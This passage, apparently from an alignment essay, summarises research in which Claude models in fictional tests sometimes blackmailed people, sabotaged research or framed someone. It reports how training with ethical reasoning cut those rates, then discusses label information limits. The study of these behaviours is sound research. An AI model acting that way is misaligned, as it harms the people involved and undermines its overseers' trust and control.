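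*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on training with explanations. Its experiments put Claude models in fictional situations where an AI could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI always behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. Adding ethical reasoning to the example answers lowered it to about 3%, and a larger dataset of about 85 million tokens (words or parts of words) lowered it to about 1%.

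Equally good results came from three million tokens of very different data, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This was about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such training persisted through later reinforcement learning.

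The training evidently helped the model act on information that was already available. Claude wrote the advice itself, and the most important step was having it rewrite each answer to fit the constitution. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. By the data processing inequality, the advice could not contain more information about Anthropic's intentions than the constitution, the researchers' instructions and Claude's existing knowledge combined. A bound on the information in a dataset does not show how much of it ordinary training will use.

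The experiments also show what happens when labels miss a kind of situation. Most of the relevant human feedback data for Claude 4 came from chats in which the AI used no tools. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that when the model had to act through tools, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including stories about badly behaved AIs. They also tried selecting training examples with the preference model from RLHF, but this worked worse than using a language model with written instructions. They think this was probably because the preference model judged behaviour in these situations poorly.

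The study did not compare principles and labels at equal human effort, so it cannot confirm the estimate of 65 to 1. It also covers a limited set of tests on one company's models. The researchers say these methods do not replace good reinforcement learning and would not stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards.

### What developers can infer from a bit total

The number of bits in a set of labels can show that the labels alone do not explain a model's behaviour. Suppose people had a million unrelated yes/no preferences, and a learner with no prior knowledge received 73,000 bits about them. Even if it used those bits as well as possible, it would get at least 34% of the preferences wrong on average, compared with 50% by guessing. A model that does much better must have relied on pretraining, or on connections between the preferences that let it generalise. Developers therefore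 have to examine a model's pretraining as well as its labels to understand why it behaves well.

The total also helps in deciding where to direct human effort. A thousand labels on a question that the model did not settle in pretraining, or settled wrongly, can be more useful than 100,000 on questions it already gets right. Wrong answers are hard to find because the model may be confident in them, so measuring its uncertainty will not reveal them all. Comparing models from different families, as Christian and colleagues did, is one way to look for them.

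The 9 kilobytes in the worked case may be enough to specify what people want. They are only about a thirtieth of the 2.3 million bits in the earlier example for the theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, but that figure depends on assumed inputs, and pretraining can supply some of the bits.

Developers also cannot conclude that 9 kilobytes is enough from the fact that a 545-byte program can teach a model to solve mathematics problems, because the number of bits does not show what the bits are about. Nine kilobytes could hold the instruction never to invent a quotation hundreds of times, but 200,000 labels from people who never check quotations would contain no information about whether they wanted real ones.
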